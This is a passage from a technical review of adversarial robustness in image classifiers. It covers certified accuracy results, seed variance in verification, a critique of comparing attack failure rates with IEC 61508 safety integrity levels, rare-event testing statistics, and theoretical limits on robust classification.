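| CIFAR-10 | Certified training, large budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
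| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The table omits smoothed classifiers because their guarantees are probabilistic. Those built on large pretrained networks have reached higher certified accuracy on sampled ImageNet images than LipNeXt has, so the ImageNet rows do not show the highest certified accuracy across all methods.

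The radius of 36/255 can't be compared directly with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, because the first is an ℓ2 length and the second is an ℓ∞ limit. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times the 0.14 that LipNeXt's 81.7% covers. An attacker limited to 36/255 in ℓ2 could change at most 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 1/255 each. The largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results is 0.42, below the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

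A certificate in ℓ2 implies one with a smaller radius in ℓ∞. For an image with n values, an ℓ2 radius R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4, so 108/255 in ℓ2 guarantees about 1.95/255 in ℓ∞. LipNeXt therefore has at least 55.8% certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ budget, while the network from certified training has 66.04% at 2/255. The comparison favours certified training, which is expected because Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for ℓ2.

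By the same conversion, a smoothing radius of 1.9 on CIFAR-10 would cover almost 9/255 in ℓ∞, slightly more than the usual budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that this approach can reach state-of-the-art certified accuracy in ℓ∞. But a radius of 1.9 requires a unanimous vote under heavy noise, and a given radius covers less in ℓ∞ on larger images. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 1.9 covers only about 1.2/255.

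At 8/255 in ℓ∞, provable robustness is still far below empirical robustness. The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified accuracy in the table. The certified network would be preferable where proof is required, but it misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, which would rule it out for most safety-related uses.

### Variation between training seeds

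Two networks with the same design, data and training method can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other random choices. All ten reached about 99.4% test accuracy. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove robustness on 100 test images at several budgets.

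At ε = 0.007 in ℓ∞, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points, so networks with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in certified robustness. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation in certified robustness ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε.

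Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that claim better certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing.

The criticism of missing confidence intervals is justified, but the comparison of sizes is weak. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not try to make proofs easier, and chose budgets at which certified robustness falls steeply, so a small difference between two networks can move many images across the threshold. Timeouts also count against a network, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks are to verify. Certified training and Lipschitz constraints control quantities that ordinary training does not, so their results could vary much less. Testing that would require repeating the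 methods in the 11 papers with many seeds.

To test whether a network with a lucky seed stays ahead on new images, they also split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' scores on the two halves. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that scored higher on one half tended to score higher on the other. For the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result does not show that a good seed's advantage fails to carry over to new images.

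A valid certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so differences between seeds do not weaken it. A manufacturer could train ten networks, choose the one with the highest certified accuracy on validation images, and measure that accuracy again on images not used in the choice. But if the manufacturer later retrains the network, even with the same method and data, it has to repeat the proofs and may find that far fewer images pass.

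## Experiments that set measured failure rates against the standards

In *Safety-critical computer vision*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023) attacked image classifiers, converted the resulting errors into failures per second, and compared these rates with the failure limits for the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard. Every configuration they tested missed the limits by many orders of magnitude. The networks were probably unfit for safety-related work, but the size of the reported gap depends on an unsound conversion from errors to failures per second.

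### Eight attacks on two small classifiers

Meyers and colleagues used a simple network for the MNIST digits and a modified ResNet, a common type of image classifier, for CIFAR-10. Both designs came from public challenges in which Madry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks. For each setting of each defence, Meyers's team trained a network for 20 passes through the training images. They counted its errors on 10,000 unaltered test images, then attacked 100 of those images.

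The eight attacks included the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Others searched for the nearest class boundary, changed one to 16 pixels by any amount, or pasted the same patch onto every image. One attack, HopSkipJump, used only the predicted class. The attacks could run for only ten iterations.

The paper describes nine kinds of defence. Some changed the images or the training, for example by adding noise, smoothing away fine detail or retraining on attacked images. Others changed the network's output by adding noise to the scores, rounding them or withholding low-confidence answers. No defence worked against every attack, and all of them lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Six of the attacks could fool the CIFAR-10 networks more than half the time.

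To compare these results with the standards, the researchers defined

failure rate = misclassified images / processing time in seconds.

The worst rates under attack were roughly 0.1 failures per second on MNIST and 100 per second on CIFAR-10. According to the paper's table, SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per second in continuous operation, and SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻¹². The MNIST rate is therefore about 10⁸ times the SIL 1 limit, and the CIFAR-10 rate is about 10¹¹ times that limit.

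### Processing time and operating time

Safety standards express failure rates per hour of equipment operation, but the paper expresses them per second of computer time spent processing test images. Suppose a network misclassifies ten of 10,000 images. Its failure rate is one per second on a chip that processes them in ten seconds, and ten per second on a chip that takes one second. In a car whose camera supplies 30 frames a second, the network would make about 108 errors an hour on either chip.

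Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful hardware would raise the failure rate, and conclude that more computing power can't solve the problem. But this means the failure rate is partly a measure of hardware speed. It also improves when a defence is slow. The researchers found that defences improved the rate mainly by taking more time, and only slightly by preventing errors.

For attacked images, the processing time includes the search for the damaging change, so a fast attack produces a higher failure rate than a slow one that fools the same images. The patch attack needed only a few milliseconds per image. A network cannot make more errors per second than the number of images it classifies per second, so the paper is wrong to claim that this attack's failure rate would go to infinity with more images.

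The paper's range for the true failure rate also mixes units. Its lower end, 10⁻⁴ failures per second, comes from accuracies of 99.96% on unaltered MNIST images and 99.83% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. An accuracy of 99.96% means four errors per 10,000 images, which becomes a rate per second only when multiplied by the number of images per second.

The CIFAR-10 accuracy is also implausible. It would mean 17 errors on the test set, whereas the best standard result in Bunzel's comparison has 50 and RobustBench's standard network has 522. A modified ResNet trained for 20 passes is very unlikely to have beaten both. The figure may be accuracy on training images, which networks often classify almost perfectly. Even if the figure were correct, a network processing 30 frames a second would misread about 180 frames an hour.

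### The claimed upper bound

Meyers and colleagues describe the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the failure rate in real use. They reason that dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor could accidentally produce an adversarial example, so a deliberate attack represents the worst that ordinary conditions could cause.

A ten-iteration attack finds only some of the damaging changes, so its success rate is a lower bound on how often the network can fail. The paper states that its attacks are not optimal and that "at best, they underestimate the failure rate", but it contradicts this by describing the result as an upper bound.

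The failure rate under attack is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use without an attacker, since random disturbances rarely line up in the most damaging direction. But it is not a guaranteed upper limit, because fog or an overturned lorry can change an image far more than the attacks did. A network that withstood every attack in the paper could still misread such a scene.

The paper also doesn't use one clear threat model. It limits most changes to "1 byte", but an image file stores each pixel value in one byte, so this could mean one step out of 255 or the whole range. The patches covered between 3% and 100% of the image, and no classifier could be expected to find the original class when a patch replaces the whole image.

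Stronger defences were available than the ones tested. The paper describes its retraining method as adding attacked images to the training set under the label "adversarial". This differs from the adversarial training that produced the robust networks on RobustBench. Feature squeezing, another defence, is meant to remove small perturbations by storing pixel values with fewer bits. The researchers tested it at 32 and 16 bits, but the original images have only eight bits per value, so it could remove very little. Many of the output defences only hide information from the attacker.

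### The paper's reading of the standards

The table's limits for continuous operation are close to those in IEC 61508, converted from hours to seconds and rounded down. The limits for on-demand operation are wrong. For SIL 1 the standard allows a probability of dangerous failure of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand, but the table gives 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ failures per second. Dividing the standard's figures by 3,600 gives roughly the table's values, so the researchers seem to have treated a probability per demand as an hourly rate. Converting a probability per demand into failures per second requires knowing how often demands occur.

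Meyers and colleagues also attribute to ISO 26262 a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations in cars and aircraft. ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles, and Texas Instruments lists its strictest hardware target as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The paper's limit equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 360 times less strict. The paper also attributes to the standard a limit of 10⁻⁶ per second for any risk of harm, which would allow a failure about every 12 days of continuous driving. The 10⁻⁸ target applies to hardware failures, not classification errors.

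The paper treats SIL 1 and SIL 2 as generally unacceptable for safety-critical systems. Under IEC 61508, however, the required level depends on the hazard, so a less dangerous machine may need only SIL 1. Meyers and colleagues also left out separate attack detectors because they held that every component must meet the standard on its own.

### A comparison in matching units

SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands, and SIL 4 allows at most one in 10,000. If each attacked image in the experiment counts as one demand and every error counts as a dangerous failure, a network that an attack fools more than half the time fails more than five times as often as SIL 1 allows and more than 5,000 times as often as SIL 4 allows.

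These factors are far smaller than 10¹¹, but they are large enough to rule out the networks for any use where attacks are likely and errors are dangerous. The sample of 100 images is large enough to support this conclusion, because the standard error at a success rate of 50% is five percentage points, and the difference from 10% is too large to be sampling error. Stronger attacks would not change the conclusion, because they could only raise the success rate.

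The researchers tested two designs, so the result doesn't extend to every network. More robust networks still exceed the limits, but by smaller factors. Under the same assumptions, even the 2024 record holder on RobustBench exceeds the SIL 4 limit by a factor of about 2,600.

### Survival time and training cost

Later work by the same group kept time as the basis for measuring robustness but dropped the direct comparison with SILs. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes a paper that applies survival analysis to networks. Doctors use this kind of statistics to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, and engineers use it to estimate how long parts last. Here the "survival time" is how long an attacker needs to cause a misclassification. The paper's score is

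training time per image / expected attack time per image.

If the score is well above 1, the paper considers the network broken, because fooling it takes less computation than training it.

The experiments covered ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Deeper networks took longer to train but were hardly more robust. They survived attacks longer mainly because they took longer to answer each query. The best survival models predicted the order of the attack times with a concordance of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

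The score is harder to justify. If training takes 10 milliseconds per image and an attack takes 1 millisecond, the score is 10. Cutting training to a tenth of the time would lower the score to 1 if the attack still took 1 millisecond, even though the network would be no more robust. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, so an attack would have to take eleven times as long to keep the score the same. A developer also pays for training once, while an attacker compares the cost of an attack with its gain.

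The results should also be read with caution. The learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 10, and many networks at the extremes would have learned little or nothing. The paper contradicts itself on its main finding. One passage reports that every configuration met the minimum requirement for the score, but the conclusion reports that all of them failed. None of the paper's four defences was adversarial training.

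Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues followed up with a study of hardware, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). They searched for training settings that gave high accuracy, with and without attacks, and short training times on several types of graphics chip. Newer chips trained networks faster, but the extra money and power they required far exceeded the gain in accuracy. The version in Meyers's thesis adds that networks trained on cheaper chips, designed for running finished networks, were more robust even after allowing for the chips' slower clocks.

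For a given set of weights, the chip affects which altered images fool the network only through rounding. Any real difference in robustness between chips must therefore come from rounding or from the training settings that suit each chip. The method may help a developer choose a cheaper way to train a network, but a lower training cost is not evidence that the network meets a failure limit.

The thesis version also claims that IEC 61508 requires more than 10¹² test samples. But the standard limits failures, and the number of tests needed to show that a system meets a limit is calculated with statistics.

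### Testing without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

If a network classified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the tester could claim an error rate of at most 0.03% on similar images. The test set is too small to support a stronger claim.

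The same rule works for operating hours if failures occur at a constant rate. To show a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, a system must run for 3 × 10⁸ hours without one. That is about 34,000 years for a single unit, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ would take ten times as long.

Even a system that meets the target could fail the test. If its true failure rate were 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would complete the test without a failure only 5% of the time. If the rate were ten times lower, it would still fail about one time in four. One failure would raise the total test time required to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

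Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered ways to avoid the long test. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, but this would mean extrapolating far beyond the observed failures. Another is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10⁸ hours. But showing that they are independent at that level would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

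In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

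At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 27 times the 10⁻⁸ target. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver is therefore much easier statistically than showing that it meets the target, but it is still impractical before the car goes on sale.

A large fleet in normal use could collect the data. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would log 3 × 10⁸ hours in one year. But the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and it applies to the software that was running at the time. If the manufacturer retrains the network halfway through the year, it must show that the change introduced no new failures before it can use the earlier hours to support a claim about the new network.

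The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, and hours of driving on dry motorways are poor evidence about performance in snow.

The test that Meyers and colleagues recommend to avoid enormous test sets can reject a bad network, but it cannot show that a good one meets the standard. On CIFAR-10 an attack took about half a second per image on average, so 100 images took about 50 seconds. If a network made no errors on those images, the rule would give a 95% upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06 failures per second, which is 60 million times the paper's limit for SIL 1. The formula for the failure rate would nevertheless give zero and pass the network.

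### Estimating rare failures

Rare-event estimation needs fewer trials because it concentrates them where failures are likely. It then corrects for the unrepresentative sample. In importance sampling, a tester might simulate heavy rain 100 times as often as it occurs and give each rainy failure a hundredth of the usual weight. The weighted average is a fair estimate of the failure rate in the usual mix of weather, but it is based on many more failures.

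Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If the linear classifier from the comparison of noise and attacks gives an image a score of 0.05, random noise at the full budget turns that score negative about three times in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 300 million noisy copies of the image to estimate that probability to within about 10%.

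With splitting, the tester starts with several thousand noisy copies and keeps the tenth with the lowest scores. Small random changes to these copies produce a new full-sized set, subject to the rule that no score may rise above the cut-off and that the copies must still follow the original noise distribution. The tester then keeps the lowest tenth again. After six rounds the remaining copies represent one millionth of all possible noise. If 32% of them have a negative score, the estimate is

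0.1⁶ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

With 6,000 copies per round and 20 small changes to each, the method needs about 700,000 evaluations, roughly 400 times fewer than ordinary sampling. This reduction depends on 20 changes being enough to make the new copies nearly independent of the old ones.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) adapted this method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The method estimates the share of inputs in a region that violate a property, such as "the class stays the same", and works on larger networks than formal verifiers could handle. Any violation it finds is a counterexample, but finding none is only statistical evidence that the property holds, because the search may have missed a small or isolated group of failures.

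O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system with learned components in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. In a simulated motorway scenario, their method was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation and, for each processor used, 10 to 300 times as fast as driving on real roads. If the 300-fold speedup carried over to a test of 3 × 10⁸ hours, 1,000 processors could finish in about six weeks.

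Simulation would solve the problem of testing time, but it would measure the failure rate under the simulator's model of traffic. An error in that model can matter more than any sampling error. If sudden lane changes cause nearly all the failures and are ten times as frequent in reality as the model assumes, the estimated failure rate will be about ten times too low, however many simulations the tester runs.

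The linear classifier shows how sensitive such estimates can be. The figure of three in ten million assumes that the noise in each pixel value is independent and evenly distributed. Suppose the tester knows only that the score has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The probability of a negative score could then be as high as

1 / (1 + (0.05/0.01)²) ≈ 4%,

more than 100,000 times the first estimate.

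Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, builds this uncertainty into a verification method. It considers every input distribution with a given mean and covariance, and looks at the average result in the worst few per cent of cases, with the tester choosing the percentage. The linear classifier would meet the criterion for the worst 4% of cases but not for the worst 1%. The guarantee is more cautious than an estimate that assumes one distribution, but it still requires the mean and covariance to be correct, and an attacker can change both.

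### Random failures and deliberate attacks

As the linear classifier showed, a low random failure rate does not limit what an attacker can do, and the difference can be far greater than in that example. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network fails whenever all 3,072 pixel values of an image lie in a particular half of their permitted ranges. An attacker who finds this region can enter it easily and has plenty of room for error. Independent random noise falls in the correct half for each value with probability 1/2, so the chance that it does so for all of them is

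(1/2)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁹²⁵.

A network with this weakness would pass any feasible random test. If its scores vary continuously with the pixel values, only a failure probability of exactly zero would rule out a region of wrong answers, and sampling can never establish that the probability is zero.

Testers can apply the 3/n rule to attacks instead of random noise. If an attack fails on 30,000 randomly chosen images, its success rate on similar images is at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If each attack counts as a demand, that is the SIL 4 limit per demand. A developer could run the test in days or weeks instead of millennia. But the bound applies only to the attack that the tester ran, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

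## What theory says about the limits

Attack experiments and proofs concern particular networks, so neither can show whether a much better network is possible. Theorists try to settle this with results that hold for every classifier, or for every method of training one. Their results support three separate claims:

- No robust classifier exists for the task.
- A robust classifier exists, but the available data are not enough to learn it.
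- A robust classifier exists, but finding it or checking it would take too much computation.

A robustness requirement has to change if no robust classifier exists. If one exists but developers lack the data or computation to train it, they may be able to meet the requirement later.

### Errors that are rare but close to most inputs

The main argument that robust classifiers cannot exist relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under such a distribution, a set that contains only a tiny share of the points can be fairly close to most of the others.

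The simplest case is Gaussian. Let each of 3,072 input values follow an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a typical input has a length of √3,072 ≈ 55. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a set of inputs with total probability μ = 10⁻⁹. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the set of this probability that stays farthest from the other inputs is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. An input's position perpendicular to that boundary is a single normal variable, so the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 6.0 from the centre. Half of all inputs lie on the boundary's side of the centre, and are therefore within 6.0 of an error. For any other error set of the same probability, at least half of all inputs are also within 6.0 of an error. In general,

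median distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

| Error probability μ | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3 |
| 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | 55 |

Making random failures a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, moves the errors less than a third farther away. A tiny random failure rate therefore does not guarantee robustness to larger changes.

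A very low error rate can still be compatible with robustness to small perturbations. In the same model, when the error rate μ is 10⁻⁹, the share of inputs within a distance t of an error is at least Φ(t − 6.0). Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to t = 2. At that distance, the minimum share is about three in 100,000, compared with 64% for a classifier with a 5% error rate.

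### Spheres, cubes and bell curves

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this effect by training networks to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random ones. But an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while 10,000 random points were all at least 1.25 apart.

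"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies classifiers that must tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. It proves that if a classifier misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Networks of very different designs came close to the largest average distance the theorem allows. The theorem limits robustness only for classifiers that make some errors, and this task can be solved without any. A classifier that compares a point's length with 1.15 is correct on both spheres and withstands any change smaller than 0.15.

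Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. They take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except possibly one. In the ℓ2 norm, a random image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

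1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

This is because the other classes together fill at least half of the cube, and nearly every point of a high-dimensional cube is close to any region that large. U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, and it equals 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. With ε = 0.5, at least 93% of such a class would be vulnerable.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about U. If a class instead fills a smaller cube that covers half the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, U is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds 18. Shafahi and colleagues also note that their result is weak in the ℓ∞ norm. At 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it sets no limit on robustness at that ε.

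The definition of failure also matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results like this one, which count any change in the predicted class as a failure, from results that require the classifier to be wrong at the altered point. Under the first definition, a classifier fails if its prediction changes, even when the alteration has changed what the image shows.

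Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the argument to a broad family of distributions, including bell curves that are wider in some directions than others. Each class has a "natural noise level" σ, and the critical budget for a classifier with a given error rate on that class is

ε_c = σ√(2 ln(1/error rate)).

Beyond ε_c the guaranteed loss of accuracy grows quickly, and at 2ε_c the robust accuracy cannot exceed the ordinary error rate. A classifier with a 1% error rate would be right on at most 1% of inputs under changes of about 6σ.

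Dohmatob also gives an ℓ∞ version, in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n, but this version cannot hold for every classifier. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹ in 3,072 dimensions, it implies that almost every input is vulnerable to changes only slightly above 0.12 per value. If inputs are standard normal, a classifier that errs only when the first value exceeds 6.0 has this error rate, yet an attacker who can move every value by 0.5 fools it on only about two inputs in 100 million. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, later proved that for such inputs, an error set defined by a threshold on a single value is the hardest kind to reach in ℓ∞.

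### Why real images may escape

Real images vary a great deal in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most others. A set of misclassified images can therefore lie at the end of a long direction, far from most images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set for the MNIST digits, containing 1% of the images and lying at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. Their trained network misclassified fewer images, only 0.7%, but its nearest errors were on average 1.3 away. Judging by the constructed set, those errors could have been about five times as far away.

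Prescott and colleagues made the same comparison for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They looked for a half-space that contained at least 5% of the images and that an attack could push as few others as possible into. The best one contained 5.2% of the test images, or 6.3% after the attack. A classifier that was wrong only inside that half-space would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had put the figure near 82% because its method searched among less suitable shapes.

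The best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so concentration does not explain most of its failures. Networks may not reach 93.7%, however, because that figure assumes a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere outside the half-space, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether such a classifier can be learned. They also count an error only when the prediction differs from the altered image's correct label, whereas RobustBench compares the prediction with the original label. The imagined classifier would therefore score lower on RobustBench if some permitted changes alter the correct label, as the human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images suggests.

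Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space. If an attacker can move a 3,072-value input by 1% of the radius of the whole space, that part is at most e^(−30.7), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the volume the classifier assigns to the class. The proof shrinks the class's region by the attack distance on every side, which removes almost all its volume in high dimensions.

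Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in regions that are far enough apart. Concentration alone is not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. The result is consistent with that of Shafahi and colleagues, whose bound places no limit on robustness when the density is high enough.

High dimensionality alone also does not make a task hopeless. Shafahi and colleagues imagined enlarging each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean length of every image and exactly doubles the change needed to fool all possible classifiers, so the task is as hard as before. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute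 at least part of the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs.

Pal and colleagues also offer human vision as an example of a robust classifier, but they do not test this with an experiment. The human study on CIFAR-10 does not settle whether human vision is robust, because its attacks targeted a network rather than people.

### The same theorem applied to noise

Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, but a tester who adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image knows the exact distribution of the noisy copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to apply the isoperimetric inequality to real classifiers. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within a distance σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse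 of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Randomised smoothing uses the same formula to calculate its certified radius.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, while the noise moves a CIFAR-sized image by about 5.5. For the median noisy copy to be at least 0.5 from an error, the error rate in this noise must be below about three in ten million. Worst-case robustness on noisy images therefore requires an extremely low random failure rate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with σ up to 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

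The theorem covers only the noisy copies of a photograph, so Ford and colleagues measured how close errors were to the originals. In most of the networks they tested, the errors were about as close as they would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise. Adversarial training moved them somewhat farther away. This suggests that the closeness of adversarial examples can be explained without any unusual mechanism. It does not show that close adversarial examples are inevitable, because a network with fewer errors in noise could have more distant ones.

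### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave an argument that does not depend on concentration. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they constructed a task in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each label y is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals y 70% of the time and −y otherwise. Every other feature is only weakly correlated with y, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

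Suppose there are 3,072 weak features and η is 0.07. Their sum has a mean of 215 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 55, so its sign is wrong for about five inputs in 100,000. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.14 can shift every mean from ηy to −ηy, and the sum then has the wrong sign almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time with or without the attack.

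A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this problem. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the same distribution as those of an ordinary −1 input. To be accurate on ordinary inputs, a classifier must rely on the weak features whenever they disagree with the strong one, and the attacker exploits this. As Dohmatob restates the theorem, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3. At 99% clean accuracy, this bound is 2.3%.

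*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the budget is large enough to move an input from one class to the other. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes related theorems that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary errors. These theorems depend on how far an attacker must move the inputs of one class before they resemble those of another. Whether a trade-off is unavoidable for photographs therefore depends on the distance between the classes.

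*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets and found it much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest member. An image moved by less than r is still closest to its own class, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. For a budget of 8/255, it is enough for images of different classes to differ by at least 16/255 in some pixel value.

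This counters the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on such images, but it relies on the distance to every possible member of each class, and a developer has only a sample. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from only the CIFAR-10 training images misclassifies most new ones. Separation among the collected images also does not prove that all possible images are separated. In the human study, an attack within 8/255 made one horse look like a dog.

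Newer theorems describe the trade-off more precisely. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems with a model flexible enough to draw any boundary. They show that the robust classifier's boundary is at most a distance of order ε or √ε from the most accurate boundary, where ε is the attack budget. Which bound applies depends on how regular the most accurate boundary is, but in both cases the distance shrinks to zero as the budget does. Earlier, more pessimistic results concerned simpler families of classifiers. The theorem's constants are not known for photographs, so it cannot be used to calculate the distance at ε = 8/255.

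*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the worst case, even with exact knowledge of the distribution. A classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, and an attacker can push nearby inputs across it. Always giving the same label removes the boundary but causes errors even without an attack. The loss is serious only if many inputs lie near the boundary, which well-separated classes would prevent.

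Adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy in practice. Limited data or a poor training method could cause this loss, so it is not good evidence that robust networks must be less accurate on clean inputs.

### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task for which a robust classifier exists. The inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre, and the two centres are opposite each other. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but to learn a robust one, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √n, where n is the number of input values.

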